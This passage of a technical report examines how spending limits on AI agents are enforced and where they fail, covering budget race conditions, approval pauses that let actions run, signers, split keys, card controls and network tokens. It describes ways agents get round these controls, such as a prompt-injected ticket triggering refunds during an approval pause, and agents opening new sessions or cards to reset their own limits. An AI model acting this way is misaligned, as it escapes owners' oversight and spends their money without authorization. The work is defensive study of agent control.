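The earlier example of three sub-agents and a $10 budget showed how separate checks can all approve the same money. *Token Budgets* measured this with three model calls at once. Each call in the main test cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the check assumed that it would cost 31. Each version of the code ran 30 times, with amounts again in thousandths of a cent:

| Version | Budget | Calls admitted | Spent | Runs over budget |
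|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Python counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split in three | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split in three | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first version checks the budget before a call and records the cost afterward. All three calls start before any cost is recorded, so each is checked against the full budget of 60. A lock prevents this by making the other calls wait while one checks the budget and reserves its share. The locked Rust version spent only 1 because it used a much shorter prompt. This makes its spending hard to compare with the others but doesn't affect how the lock works.

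Here too, avoiding the race meant refusing calls that the budget could have covered. Two calls would have cost 46, within the budget of 60, but the locked Python counter admitted only one because each had to reserve 31, for a total of 62. If a refused call tried again after the first one settled, 37 would be free and the counter would admit it. Splitting the budget was stricter because each call got 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none could run until the budget rose to 100.

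The 30 failures in 30 runs also depend on the chosen budget. Three calls cost 69, and the unlocked code overspent only when the budget was below that. A developer who tests such code with a generous budget won't see the race until later, when the money is running out.

The Rust library's compile-time check rejected all three attempts to write the unlocked version, which makes the protection harder to forget. However, the library's limit was no tighter than a correct counter's, and for a single agent, four lines of Python performed just as well.

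### Actions that run while the agent waits for approval

When a spending check flags an unusual payment, the agent's framework often pauses and asks a person to approve it. Frameworks also let an operator cancel a run or set a timeout, which matters when an agent is looping.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) tested whether these controls stop an agent's actions. Khan wrote small workflows for six frameworks, with no model involved, and decided in advance what would count as a failure. Each action added an entry to a log, which showed whether the action ran during a pause or after a cancellation.

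Five of the six frameworks can pause for approval before an action: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, another action executed during the pause. This test does not apply to CrewAI, which collects a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

The pause stops only the branch of work that asked for approval. Suppose the research agent starts two purchases in one step, and the first needs the owner's approval. The owner may think the whole agent has stopped while the second purchase goes through, and rejecting the first then won't stop the second.

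Khan tested 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows to see which actions run while an approval is pending. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request but on another branch ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions after the approval on the same path did, nor did any of the 331 actions in later steps on other branches. A developer can therefore make a LangGraph payment wait for the answer by placing it after the approval on the same path.

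The other controls had similar gaps:

- After an approval, both versions of LangGraph restarted the interrupted step from the beginning. A payment made earlier in that step would happen twice, unless an idempotency key stopped the repeat. Three other frameworks kept a record of completed work and did not repeat it.
- After a cancellation, an action already running on a separate thread still finished in all five Python frameworks. If the owner cancels a looping agent, one more payment may go through.
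- Timeouts varied more. Some frameworks reported a timeout and then let the action finish, while the OpenAI Agents SDK refused to put a timeout on a tool that it could not interrupt.

Khan tested whether models would run into the approval problem by connecting four of them to LangGraph and running 1,200 tasks. In 215 of those tasks, an action ran during the pause: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. Whenever a model issued the consequential call together with another call, the action ran before anyone could reject it.

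The 215 runs don't measure how often this happens in practice, because Khan chose three tasks that tended to make models issue several calls at once. His workflow also put the consequential action on a different branch from the approval request, the arrangement in which the pause fails. Models varied in how often they issued the calls together.

Ordinary benchmark episodes rarely triggered the problem. Khan ran two models on τ-bench, a set of retail and airline customer-service tasks written by other researchers. None of the 71 turns containing an action that would need approval also contained a harmless lookup, which was the combination he had counted in the live runs. GPT-4o issued two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 turns in that group, and Claude never did. The models mostly gathered information first and then acted one step at a time.

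How often this happens seems to depend a lot on the task, though. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that plainly required two actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. The reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks contain at least two consequential actions. An agent that buys one dataset at a time will probably trigger the problem less often than one that pays a batch of invoices.

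### How much of this rests on one researcher

Khan wrote both preprints alone, so they do not independently confirm each other. Each proposes a tool he built, the Rust library in one and a gate outside the agent frameworks in the other. The overshoot counts and the 215 live runs come from his own test programs. He has published the code for *Token Budgets* and estimates that repeating its live test takes half an hour and costs about 50 cents.

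Other people have also reported some of these failures. The bug reports in the budget catalog come from users and developers of many projects. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan also cites 13 public reports in which a stop control failed, including resumed runs that started again from the beginning. Khan had reported a bug in which a crash made LangGraph repeat an action, and several developers reproduced it on different operating systems. None of the 13 reports describes an action running while its user was deciding on an approval, so the evidence for that failure still comes from Khan's own tests.

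Li and colleagues found related weaknesses in different software. The coding agents they tested could report that they had stopped a task while the underlying process kept running. They also found no limits on the number of files or processes, or on memory or token use. These results agree with Khan's findings on cancellation and missing budgets but don't confirm his figures. Concordat's dollar budget is another independent example, because bugs let its runners continue after the budget was spent.

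### What better code can and cannot fix

Better code can fix most of the failures in these experiments. It can track total dollars spent instead of limiting steps, and reserve the cost of each call beforehand instead of checking the budget too late. A lock, or a budget split in advance, prevents the race. The workflow can place payments that need approval after the approval step. Owners should make these ordinary fixes whatever the payment rail enforces, because buggy and looping agents are likely to be more common than hostile ones.

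A more robust workflow engine fixes some of these problems but not all. Khan tested Temporal, which records each completed step so that it can recover after a crash. Temporal did not repeat a completed action after a restart, but it still let an action on another branch run while the workflow waited for approval. Temporal has no documented guarantee against this, so developers have to build the restriction themselves.

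Repairs of this kind don't help when the agent skips the check. *Token Budgets* says its library does not defend against an adversary, because the compiler's guarantee covers only code that uses the library's budgets. In the experiments, every call in the library's runs went through the check, so the zeros in the tables show only that the check works when the code uses it.

Li and colleagues studied this dependence on cooperation in coding agents, though not for payments. They looked in today's agents for equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, and judged 65 missing and 26 degraded. A degraded mechanism works, but its protection depends on the model following an instruction or on a check that doesn't cover every path. They consider a degraded mechanism more dangerous than no protection, because the system looks protected.

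The researchers tested 25 of the mechanisms on the three coding agents mentioned earlier. Sixteen results matched their judgment, seven made it more precise, and two showed that a mechanism was degraded rather than missing. Most of the other judgments rest on documentation and design. The tests covered one model and particular product versions, and did not measure how often attacks succeed. The study is good evidence that some boundaries depend on the model's compliance, but an owner can't use it to estimate how often that compliance will fail.

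How often an approval step fails can differ greatly between models. Khan put an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and gave the ticket to four models, 100 times each. The refund ran during the approval pause in 95 runs with GPT-4o, 19 with Llama 3.3, 7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The framework and its approval step were the same each time, so switching models alone can make a rare failure frequent.

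## Gateways and signers that hold the key the agent lacks

In Khan's refund test, changing the model made an unapproved refund less likely, but every model still had a working refund tool. An owner can take away the agent's ability to issue refunds by keeping the payment credential out of its reach.

A payment rail that refuses unsigned transactions doesn't limit an agent that holds the full key, because the agent can sign payments over its limit. If a component outside the agent holds the key instead and signs only payments within the limit, the rail's refusal of unsigned transactions also enforces the limit. For example, if a $250 payment is over the limit, the component won't sign it, and the rail will reject it if the agent submits it unsigned.

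### Where the credential goes

With a gateway, the agent sends an ordinary request for the dataset but leaves out the supplier's API key or the card number. The gateway checks the supplier, the price and the day's total, adds the credential and sends the request itself. The agent can't change the request after the check, and the approval lapses once the request has gone out. An API key doesn't fix the charge, so a supplier that bills the account later can bill more than the price the gateway checked. The key can also leak to the agent if the supplier's server repeats the request's headers in an error message, as some do for debugging.

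A policy-checking signer keeps the key and leaves the sending to the agent. DFNS, which sells wallet software, describes how this works with x402. The supplier's 402 reply contains the amount, the asset, the recipient and a nonce (a number used only once). The agent forwards these to the signer, which checks them against the owner's policy and returns a signature. The agent then completes the x402 exchange as usual.

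The signature binds the approval to one payment. DFNS uses ERC-3009, a standard for token transfers that someone other than the payer can submit. The signed message contains the payer, the payee, the amount, the period in which the transfer is valid, and the nonce. If the agent changes $2 to $250 or replaces the supplier's address, the signature no longer matches and the token's contract rejects the transfer. The contract also rejects a late transfer or a second use of the nonce. This works only if the signer builds the message from the values it checked. A signer that accepts a finished digest, a short number computed from the message, can approve a description of a $2 payment and sign a $250 one.

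With a split key, the agent keeps part of the signing power, but not enough to pay alone. In a simplified form of the Schnorr signature, the private key is a large number x, which the owner splits so that x = x₁ + x₂. The agent holds x₁ and the authorizer holds x₂. To pay, the agent sends the authorizer the proposed payment m. If m is within the limit, each side picks a secret random number, k₁ or k₂, and they exchange values derived from those numbers. From these values, the public key and m, both sides compute the same hash e. The agent contributes s₁ = k₁ + e·x₁ and the authorizer contributes s₂ = k₂ + e·x₂, with all sums taken modulo a fixed prime. Together they give

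s₁ + s₂ = (k₁ + k₂) + e·(x₁ + x₂) = k + e·x

where k = k₁ + k₂. This is an ordinary signature under the full key, which neither side ever held. Because e depends on every field of m, including the amount, payee and expiry, the authorizer's half for a $2 payment can't complete a signature on a $250 one. Real protocols add steps so that neither side can choose its random number after learning the other's. The ECDSA signatures of ordinary Ethereum accounts need a more complicated exchange.

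Splitting the key also prevents the authorizer, or anyone who breaks into it, from spending the money alone. But if either side loses its share, no one can spend the money. To guard against this, an owner can make three shares, any two of which can sign, but the limit then depends on keeping the spare share away from the agent.

A funded balance needs no approval step. The owner puts $100 in a separate wallet, and the rail rejects any payment the balance doesn't cover, even if the agent holds the wallet's entire key. This stops the $250 payment and ends the loop after fifty calls. The balance doesn't enforce the $5 limit or check the payee, so a manipulated agent can send the whole $100 to an attacker at once. And if the owner tops the wallet up to $100 every midnight, the agent can spend $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after.

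### Tying an approval to one payment

An approval for "a payment to the supplier" does little to limit spending if the agent can fill in the amount afterwards. *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* (Hawkins, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, requires the signature on a payment instruction to cover the payee, the amount with its unit, the rail, an identifier for the intended payment, and a digest of the permission the agent is using. It also requires whoever carries out the payment to treat any term outside the signature as unauthorized.

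The unit matters because blockchains store amounts as whole numbers. USDC has six decimal places, so a $250 payment appears as 250,000,000. A signer that applied the eighteen decimal places many tokens use would calculate a tiny fraction of a cent and approve the payment.

Unlike a nonce, which changes with each new signature, the payment identifier can serve as an idempotency key taken from an invoice number. The executor, Hawkins's term for the party that carries out payments, must refuse a second payment with the same identifier. The digest shows which permission applies when one key has several. If the research agent may spend $100 on data and $500 on computing, an executor that checked only the key could let it spend the computing budget on data.

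Like separate rails, separate gateways can't enforce a daily spending limit. Hawkins therefore requires a permission with a limit on total spending to name one executor, which must check the total and settle the payment in one atomic step. The limit must cover a rolling window, such as the past 24 hours, so that an agent can't spend one day's limit just before midnight and the next day's just after.

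Expiry limits how long a mistake can last. A signer can't recall a signature it has given out, so a signed payment stays usable until it expires, even if the owner has since lowered the limit. Hawkins prefers short-lived permissions that the owner renews, because the owner can stop the agent by not renewing them, without relying on a cancellation message getting through.

### Fireblocks: limits at the signer

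Fireblocks, which manages keys for businesses that hold digital assets, publishes an x402 client that combines a signer with a funded vault account. The agent requests a signature from Fireblocks for each payment.

The client has no spending limit in its own code. By default, it checks whether the vault holds enough money before it requests a signature, but the documentation calls this check "a convenience". A funded vault pays whatever the merchant quotes unless a rule forbids it. With $300 in the vault and no rules, the research agent's $250 payment would go through.

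The real limits are rules that Fireblocks applies to each signing request. For the research agent, the settings could look like this:

| Setting | Where it applies | Value | Holds if the agent is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance check | Agent code | On | No |
| Allowed merchant websites | Agent code | Supplier's site | No |
| Cap per payment | Signer | $5 | Yes |
| Cap per day | Signer | $100 | Yes |
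| Allowed recipients | Signer | Supplier's address | Yes |
| Approval by a person | Signer | Above $2 | Yes |
| Vault balance | Blockchain | $100 | Yes |

The agent's machine still stores one private key, which authenticates its requests to Fireblocks. A thief who copies it can request signatures, but Fireblocks applies the same rules to those requests. With these settings, the thief could pay only the supplier, up to $100 a day.

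The recipient rule may be less strict than it appears. The signer's list contains blockchain addresses, while the list of websites is in the agent's code. One of Fireblocks' examples allows payments to a facilitator's settlement contracts. If many merchants collect through the same contract, the rule would allow payments to a fraudulent shop that uses it as well as to the supplier.

Variable prices also weaken the binding because, as Fireblocks notes, the payer signs only a ceiling under x402's *upto* scheme. The company recommends fixed amounts when the agent reads untrusted web pages. If the owner allows *upto*, the daily cap should count the full ceiling until the payment settles.

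Fireblocks recommends that a company with many agents give each one its own vault and API user, so that a compromised agent can't spend another's money. It also recommends requiring two approvers for any change to the rules. All of this comes from Fireblocks's own documentation, which describes how the controls should work but doesn't report any attempt to break them.

### AgentCore: a budget for each session

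Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a similar service on Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The service became generally available on August 18, 2026, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). The money stays in a wallet from Coinbase or Privy, Stripe's wallet service, and AgentCore stores the credentials it needs to request signatures from the wallet provider.

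Before the agent can pay, someone has to open a payment session, which has an expiry time and, optionally, a budget, according to AWS's *Create a payment session*. When the supplier quotes a price, the agent's code sends AgentCore the session, the wallet and the payment details. The example in AWS's *Process a payment* includes the amount, asset, blockchain, recipient and a timeout of 300 seconds. AgentCore checks the budget, has the payment signed and returns the signature, which the agent passes on to the supplier. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* says that AgentCore restores the budget if signing fails after it has deducted the amount from it. A successful reply means only that the payment has been signed, so the supplier may not have collected the money yet.

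A session caps total spending and duration, but not the size of each payment. With a $100 session, the research agent couldn't pay $250 but could pay $90. AWS recommends a separate policy engine to control which paid tools an agent may call and with what parameters. That engine could enforce the $5 limit only if the price were among the parameters, and with x402 the price often arrives after the call.

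Because budgets apply per session, ten sessions of $100 allow $1,000. An agent that can open sessions can therefore get around the limit without access to a key. AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* warns customers not to let one role both create sessions and make payments. Its sample setup splits these permissions between two roles and explicitly bars the role that creates sessions from paying. The AWS blog post's claim that no single role can both raise a budget and spend against it is true only while the customer keeps the roles apart. A developer who gives the agent both roles gets no error, and the agent can then reset its own limit.

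AgentCore makes it easier than Fireblocks does to give each task its own budget, which expires with the session. Fireblocks' rules cover more of what the research agent's owner wants, because they include a cap per payment and a list of recipients.

### APEX: measurements of a small gateway

In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) built and measured a payment gateway with spending limits. It simulates UPI, India's instant bank payment system, and doesn't move real money. When a client requests data, it receives a price and a reference number, which it sends to a payment service. The service allows up to $10 per payment and $100 per day. If the payment passes, the service returns a single-use token with a signature over the reference, the amount and an expiry time.

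A script ran six scenarios twice in each of three modes:

| Mode | Requests blocked | Recorded spending | Average time in the ordinary scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment required | 0 | $0 | 9.2 ms |
| Payment without limits | 40 | $550 | 107.4 ms |
| Payment with limits | 70 | $400 | 86.9 ms |

The paper reports the drop from $550 to $400 as a 27.3% reduction in spending. The whole difference comes from two scenarios, one with twenty attempted $10 purchases and the other with fifteen, which the daily limit cut to ten each. More attempts in either scenario would have produced a bigger reduction, so the percentage depends on the script and can't be used to predict what an owner would save. The totals appear to count only one of the two runs, which doesn't affect the percentage.

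The timings are more useful. Requiring a payment added most of the delay. Purchases with limits were faster on average than those without, probably because the service refused half of the limited purchases early, so the limit check itself must take little time.

The gateway blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a token and all 20 invalid tokens. The expiry test waited only two seconds, and tokens last 300 seconds, so no expired token was tested. Simultaneous payments weren't tested either, so the results don't rule out the race condition that affected the unlocked counters in *Token Budgets*.

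APEX also shows that a spending limit can depend on the agent's cooperation even when a gateway holds the key. Each payment request names the mode the service should apply, so a client can choose to pay without limits. Another endpoint clears the ledger, including the day's spending. Both exist to make the experiments easy to run, and anyone who deploys the code would have to remove them or block the agent's access to them.

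### Closing the network around the agent

A signer protects one wallet. If the agent's tools carry payment credentials, the owner must also control how those tools reach the outside world. Khan built SoundGate to do this and fix the failures he measured in agent frameworks. A 22-line wrapper around each tool submits every consequential action to a separate program, the gate, and performs the action only if the gate releases it. The gate holds actions that need approval and refuses duplicates, rejected actions and anything from a canceled run.

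When Khan repeated his 1,200 live tasks with the gate, no action ran during an approval pause. SoundGate doesn't track spending, so an owner would have to add a budget check such as the admission rule.

The wrapper alone is a cooperative check, because a tool that a developer forgets to wrap can bypass the gate. Khan therefore used either an isolated network or kernel filters in Linux to let the tools' processes reach only the gate's address. An unwrapped tool then fails with a "Network is unreachable" error the first time it tries to connect, so the developer finds the mistake before it costs anything. Khan also tested three routes that don't use the network: writing a file, opening a local socket and sharing memory. All three worked until he added a filter on system calls, which blocked them all.

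The gate added little delay. In 20 customer-service episodes from τ-bench, it handled 20 consequential actions and refused none. The median delay was 1.1 milliseconds and the maximum was 3.3, while a typical episode took more than half a minute. These delays exclude the time a person would take to decide, because the test approved every action immediately.

Khan's guarantee holds if every action with an outside effect gets a release from the gate first. The closed network ensures this for network traffic, but two practical problems remain. The tools can't reach the supplier even after a release, so something on the gate's side would have to send the payment, much as a gateway does. The agent also needs to reach its language model. Khan avoided this need in the closed-network tests by using scripted plans. In KAIROS, Hempel and colleagues allow traffic to the model's provider and assume that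 the provider doesn't work with the attacker.

SoundGate's approvals are also less specific than a payment signature. Each approval carries an authentication code computed from the run, the decision, and a key that names the action. The code covers the amount and payee only if the key includes them. Khan gives `charge_card` as an example of a key, and an approval under that name would work for a charge of $2 or $250. He also describes keys computed from a tool's arguments, which would tie the approval to the amount.

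Closing every route gives the owner a place to stop payments, but someone still has to decide which ones to stop. Hempel and colleagues call the first problem confinement and the second authorization. A manipulated research agent could pay an attacker $5 at a time while staying within its boundary and its limits. To catch such cases, KAIROS holds a doubtful action while the agent continues, then judges the action by what happens next. This rarely helps with purchases, because an agent that needs the purchased data can't continue without it, so the monitor has to decide before the request goes out. Refusing every doubtful action also prevents the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. On the AgentDojo benchmark, a strict version completed 42.7% of them, compared with 85.1% for the version that could wait and consult a language model.

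### Ways around the missing key

A signer's limit covers only the credential the signer holds. If the research agent finds an old card number in a configuration file, it can pay $250 without the signer. Before relying on the limit, an owner should search the agent's files, environment variables and tool settings for anything else the agent could use to pay.

The risk from a direct network route depends on where the credential is. An agent with unrestricted internet access still can't spend from a Fireblocks vault, because it lacks the signature. The same access would let the agent bypass SoundGate's wrapper if the tool behind the wrapper held the card number.

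Giving the agent access to an administrator's key is worse, because the agent can then raise the limit and spend under the new one. AWS offers a skill that lets an AI coding agent create the payment manager, credential provider, wallet connection and session. This saves work, but the coding agent needs administrator permissions. If the same agent later makes purchases with those permissions, it can open a session with a higher limit whenever it runs out of budget. Fireblocks recommends a second approver, but this helps only if the agent can't also access that person's login.

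If the gateway or signer that holds the key goes down, the agent can't pay, whatever its code does. Khan tested this by killing the gate in the middle of a session. The wrapper refused the next action. After a restart, the gate restored its records from a log and still recognized an earlier action as a duplicate.

The drawback is that urgent payments stop too. Hawkins requires an executor to report "refused" and "could not be evaluated" as different results. Otherwise, operators can't tell an outage from a policy decision, and they come under pressure to let payments through unchecked. For payments during an outage, the owner can give the agent a separate wallet holding $10. This deliberately gives the agent a second credential, but the balance limits the loss without relying on the agent's code.

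### What attestation of the agent's software adds

A signature shows which key approved a payment, but not which program used the key. If someone replaces the research agent's code and leaves its key in place, every request looks as authentic as before.

Hawkins proposes to close this gap with hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a statement identifying the software running on it. The agent runs in a protected environment that generates a private key, which never leaves it. The signed statement contains the matching public key and a digest of the software. Before each payment, the executor sends a fresh random number and receives a new statement that includes it, so nobody can replay an old one. The executor refuses the payment if the digest differs from that of the version the owner approved.

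Attestation proves that the approved code is running, not that it is correct. If the approved version misplaces a decimal point, it passes the check and offers $250. Prompt injection also passes the check, because a hostile web page changes what the model reads without changing the program's digest. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the digest doesn't cover the model.

The check can also pass when other software made the decision. If any program inside the protected environment can call its signing function, an unapproved program could sign a payment, and the key, signature and attestation would all be valid. Hawkins therefore requires that only the approved component can trigger a payment signature, and only after its own checks.

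The draft dates from August 2026 and isn't a standard. Hawkins runs a payment service whose key stays in a protected environment of this kind, but he notes that the service predates the draft and doesn't implement it as written. Nobody has yet shown how the full procedure performs. Attestation may be more useful for the signer than for the agent. A signer that only compares amounts and payees with a list can be small enough for people to review completely, and attestation would then show that nobody has replaced the reviewed version.

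## Limits enforced by card issuers and banks

A signer limits an agent by keeping the key away from it. A payment card can have a limit that works even when the agent has the full card number, because the merchant normally needs approval from the issuer, the bank or company that provides the card and decides on each charge. If the research agent's owner sets a $5 cap on the card, the issuer declines a $250 charge even if the agent's code doesn't check spending.

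Card limits are not fully exact because a card payment has two stages, often a day or more apart, and the issuer applies the limit only in the first.

### From approval to clearing

Suppose the data supplier accepts cards, and the owner uses the service described in Stripe's *Issuing for agents* to give the research agent a card with limits of $5 per payment and $100 per day. The agent enters the card number at the supplier's checkout. The supplier requests approval for a $2 payment, and the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, passes the request to Stripe.

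According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe checks that the card is active, that the balance behind it is sufficient and that the owner's limits allow the charge. If so, Stripe either approves the payment or asks the owner's server first. On approval, Stripe holds $2 of the owner's balance, much as an authorizer makes a reservation, but doesn't move any money yet.

The supplier then captures the payment, claiming the approved money. The charge usually clears one or two days after the approval, and Stripe records the final amount. Stripe's totals include approved payments as well as captured ones, so a looping agent can't escape the daily limit by spending faster than charges clear. But captures on approved payments "always succeed", so after the approval the owner can only ask for the money back.

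### What an issuer can check

The approval request contains little information. Stripe's example has the amount and the merchant's name, category code, city and country. With Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, an owner can cap each payment or the total for a period, and allow or block categories and countries. Blocking particular merchants by identifier is still in private preview. Checkout.com's *Controls* covers totals, categories and individual merchants. Cross River's *Velocity controls* also cap the number of transactions, and its totals can run from a day to the card's lifetime. A lifetime total suits an agent with a fixed project budget because the limit never resets.

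At Stripe, a spending limit for one category doesn't block purchases in others. If the owner allows $100 a day for information services and sets nothing else, the agent can still buy electronics. Setting that limit may also remove Stripe's default limit of $500 a day on new cards, which applies only if the owner sets no spending limits. The owner therefore needs a list of allowed categories as well as a limit on total spending.

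A daily limit also depends on when the day starts. Stripe's page for agents describes its period limits as rolling, but according to its page on spending controls, every date-based period starts at midnight UTC. If the limit resets at midnight UTC, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter, the agent can spend one day's limit just before the reset and the next day's just after.

Like AgentCore's session budgets, card limits add up when an agent has several cards. To cap the total, the owner can also set a limit on the cardholder, which Stripe applies across all of that holder's cards. Stripe lets customers with the right permissions have an AI agent create cards and cardholders. A purchasing agent with those permissions could give itself a new card under a new cardholder.

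The issuer usually doesn't learn what the agent bought. Stripe's example request has no list of items, so a correct dataset and a useless one look the same if they cost $2 at the same shop. The request also omits the user's instructions and the web page that led the agent to buy. Owners can attach notes to a card, such as an order number, and Stripe includes them in each request, but the notes describe what the owner expected, not what the merchant sold. Fuel cards for company fleets are an exception because Stripe receives some details of the fuel, some of them after the purchase.

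Even the basic fields may be unreliable. Visa warns in its terms that its business payment controls depend on the presence and quality of the data in the transaction message. The controls work only for payments that pass through Visa's own processing network.

### An authorizer that the issuer calls

Stripe can forward each request that passes its own checks to a server run by the owner, which has two seconds to approve or decline it. This makes an external authorizer an enforced check rather than a cooperative one, because the issuer calls it and the agent can't avoid the check by skipping a call in its own code.

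The server can apply rules that the card settings lack. It can compare the merchant with the one in the card's notes, or decline a fifth payment within a minute. It can enter the charge in a ledger that also covers x402 payments and bank transfers. It still doesn't receive the contents of the basket, but it may have a record of which task the agent is working on.

If the server doesn't answer in time, Stripe approves or declines the request according to the owner's setting. Declining is usually safer. Without such a server, Stripe approves any request that passes its own checks.

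### When the total is out of date

Checking a limit on one payment requires only the amount in the request. Checking a daily limit also requires the day's total, which Stripe updates "on a best-effort basis", with a delay of up to 30 seconds.

The looping research agent spends $2 every three seconds. With an up-to-date total, the issuer would decline the fifty-first payment. If the total is 30 seconds old, it omits about ten payments and shows roughly $80, so the issuer keeps approving. The excess is the rate of spending multiplied by the delay:

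($2 ÷ 3 seconds) × 30 seconds = $20

The loop therefore stops at about $120. The 30 seconds is the longest delay Stripe tells customers to expect, not a measured average, and other issuers may be faster or slower.

An excess of $20 is tolerable, but a faster agent would overspend by more. Ten payments of $5 every second would add $1,500 in 30 seconds, unless the merchant or a fraud check intervened first. For the slow loop, the owner could set the card's daily limit at $80 to keep actual spending near $100. It is better to keep the total on the server that answers Stripe's requests, because a server that reserves each amount atomically doesn't depend on Stripe's delayed total. Keeping the funded balance small also limits the loss.

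### Charges that exceed the approval or never had one

The final charge can be higher than the approved amount, for example when a restaurant adds a tip or a merchant makes a mistake. In Stripe's example, the issuer approves $75 and the merchant collects $92. Stripe acknowledges that later tips and fees can push spending over a limit. The research agent's $5 payment could similarly clear at $6.

Hotels often request more than the amount first approved, such as another $20 for room service on top of an approved $100. Stripe treats the increase as a new request, so the owner's server can decline the $20 while the $100 stays approved.

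A merchant can also collect money without asking for approval, which card companies call a force post. Card network rules require the issuer to process it. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* gives the example of a single-use card. Stripe cancels the card after a $15 payment, but a later $5 force post still goes through. Stripe says the owner might have to file a dispute.

Sometimes the card network decides on a payment in the issuer's place. If Stripe times out or has an error, and the customer has set up rules for this case, the network approves or declines the payment under those rules. The network may approve a payment that Stripe declined. Stripe doesn't hold any money for that payment, but the merchant may still collect.

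Holds can also end too early. Stripe may release the hold on an approved payment after some time and return the amount to the balance, even though the merchant can still capture the payment later. Zhu and Wang's rule for reservations was to keep the money set aside until the payment can no longer happen. An owner with a separate ledger can follow that rule even if Stripe releases the hold. Stripe also permits recurring charges on expired cards, so an owner who wants to block them has to cancel the card.

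Most of these gaps depend on the merchant, so an agent stuck in a loop can't exploit them on its own. They matter more if a manipulated agent gives the card number to a dishonest merchant, which can then try to collect more than the issuer approved.

### Single-use virtual cards

A virtual card is a card number without a plastic card, and the issuer can cancel it automatically after one payment. If the looping agent pays with such a card, its first $2 call succeeds and the next one fails. The loop can continue only if something keeps issuing new cards. The component that creates the cards therefore has to apply the daily limit, and the agent must not control that component.

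Stripe enforces the limit on the number of payments without needing the agent or the merchant to cooperate, except for the force posts described above. It counts a payment of more than $1 once it is approved. Payments of $1 or less count only after the merchant captures them, because many merchants test a card with a tiny charge that they never collect. Declined requests don't count, so an agent can try again with a smaller amount.

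A single-use card with no amount limit could still pay the mistaken $250, because canceling a card after one payment doesn't limit the size of that payment. Fluz, which also issues virtual cards, advises customers in *Create Single Use Virtual Cards* to set a spending limit and a lock date if a second charge would be a real loss. It recommends a lifetime limit because a daily or monthly limit resets, which would make the money available again if somebody unlocked the card. Fluz also warns that a merchant's test charge may lock the card before the real purchase.

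Stripe uses one-time cards in Link, its consumer wallet, which has more than 300 million users. Stripe creates a virtual card for the exact purchase amount and charges the consumer's real card just after the purchase, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Andriotis, Glickman and Heeb that Mint republished. The merchant therefore charges the virtual card, and the consumer's bank handles a separate charge from Stripe. If the bank sees only Stripe's charge, a rule there to block a particular shop might not work.

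Merchants have complained to Visa and Mastercard that they pay higher fees on average for the virtual cards than for the consumer's own card, because the virtual cards count as commercial cards. Some merchants also report trouble with returns.

### Network tokens for agents

A network token is a substitute that Visa or Mastercard provides for a card number. Phone wallets already use these tokens to hide the card number from shops. The network can also bind a token to a specific agent and connect it to what the user asked for.

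Visa says its service for agents checks each payment twice. The user first gives an instruction and confirms it with a passkey, a login credential stored on the user's device. When the agent requests payment credentials for a specific amount and merchant, Visa compares that request with the user's instruction. When the merchant later asks for approval, Visa compares the merchant's request with the agent's. If the user allowed $5 and the agent requested $250, the payment should fail at the first check, before the merchant receives a usable credential.

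Visa makes these comparisons outside the agent, so they don't depend on its cooperation. But Visa describes the service as still in development. The agent and the merchant's bank may use different identifiers for the same merchant, and Visa states that it needs a way to link them. Without that link, Visa could confirm the amount but couldn't reliably confirm the recipient.

In separate instructions for developers, Visa requires a passkey before an agent can create a purchase instruction, unless Visa has approved an exception. Agent companies must also register so Visa can validate their agents' signatures. The card issuer may verify the cardholder during enrollment. The developer instructions don't require the issuer to compare later charges with what the user allowed, so an owner who wants a limit at the issuer should also set an ordinary card limit.

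Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent* describes a related pilot. An agent sends a statement of what the customer wants, and the Visa Acceptance Platform uses it to verify that the agent's actions match. This check depends on the statement being accurate. If a manipulated agent could write the statement without the customer's confirmation, the platform would be comparing the purchase with the agent's own claim about what the customer wants.

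In Mastercard's agent program, retailers receive purchase data that can include the basket, the transaction limit and the period in which the instruction is valid. Mastercard presents the data as an audit trail that may help avoid or resolve disputes, but an audit trail doesn't by itself stop a payment. As of September 2025, Mastercard planned to enable all its US cardholders for the program by that year's holiday season, starting with Citi and U.S. Bank customers.

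Visa brought agent payments to ChatGPT in June 2026. Users can link a Visa card and have ChatGPT buy from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa, Ortutay and Sweet of the Associated Press reported in *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping*, published in the Los Angeles Times. Visa promised spending limits, mandatory approval steps and lists of approved merchants. Its product chief, Jack Forestell, gave the example of buying headphones for under $150.

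The announcement, as reported, does not specify whether Visa, the card issuer or ChatGPT refuses a purchase above $150. If only ChatGPT applies the limit, it is a check on the agent's side. Visa expects that people will approve most purchases themselves at first. Forestell imagined an agent that, after a thousand approvals, asks whether it should stop asking for approval. If the user agrees, the spending limit has to replace the approvals as the check on the agent's purchases.

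### AP2 mandates

AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, uses mandates to carry the user's limits to the other parties in a purchase. A user who won't be present signs an open mandate, which sets conditions but doesn't name a particular purchase. The agent later signs a closed mandate for one purchase and presents both. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how much it pays and to whom.

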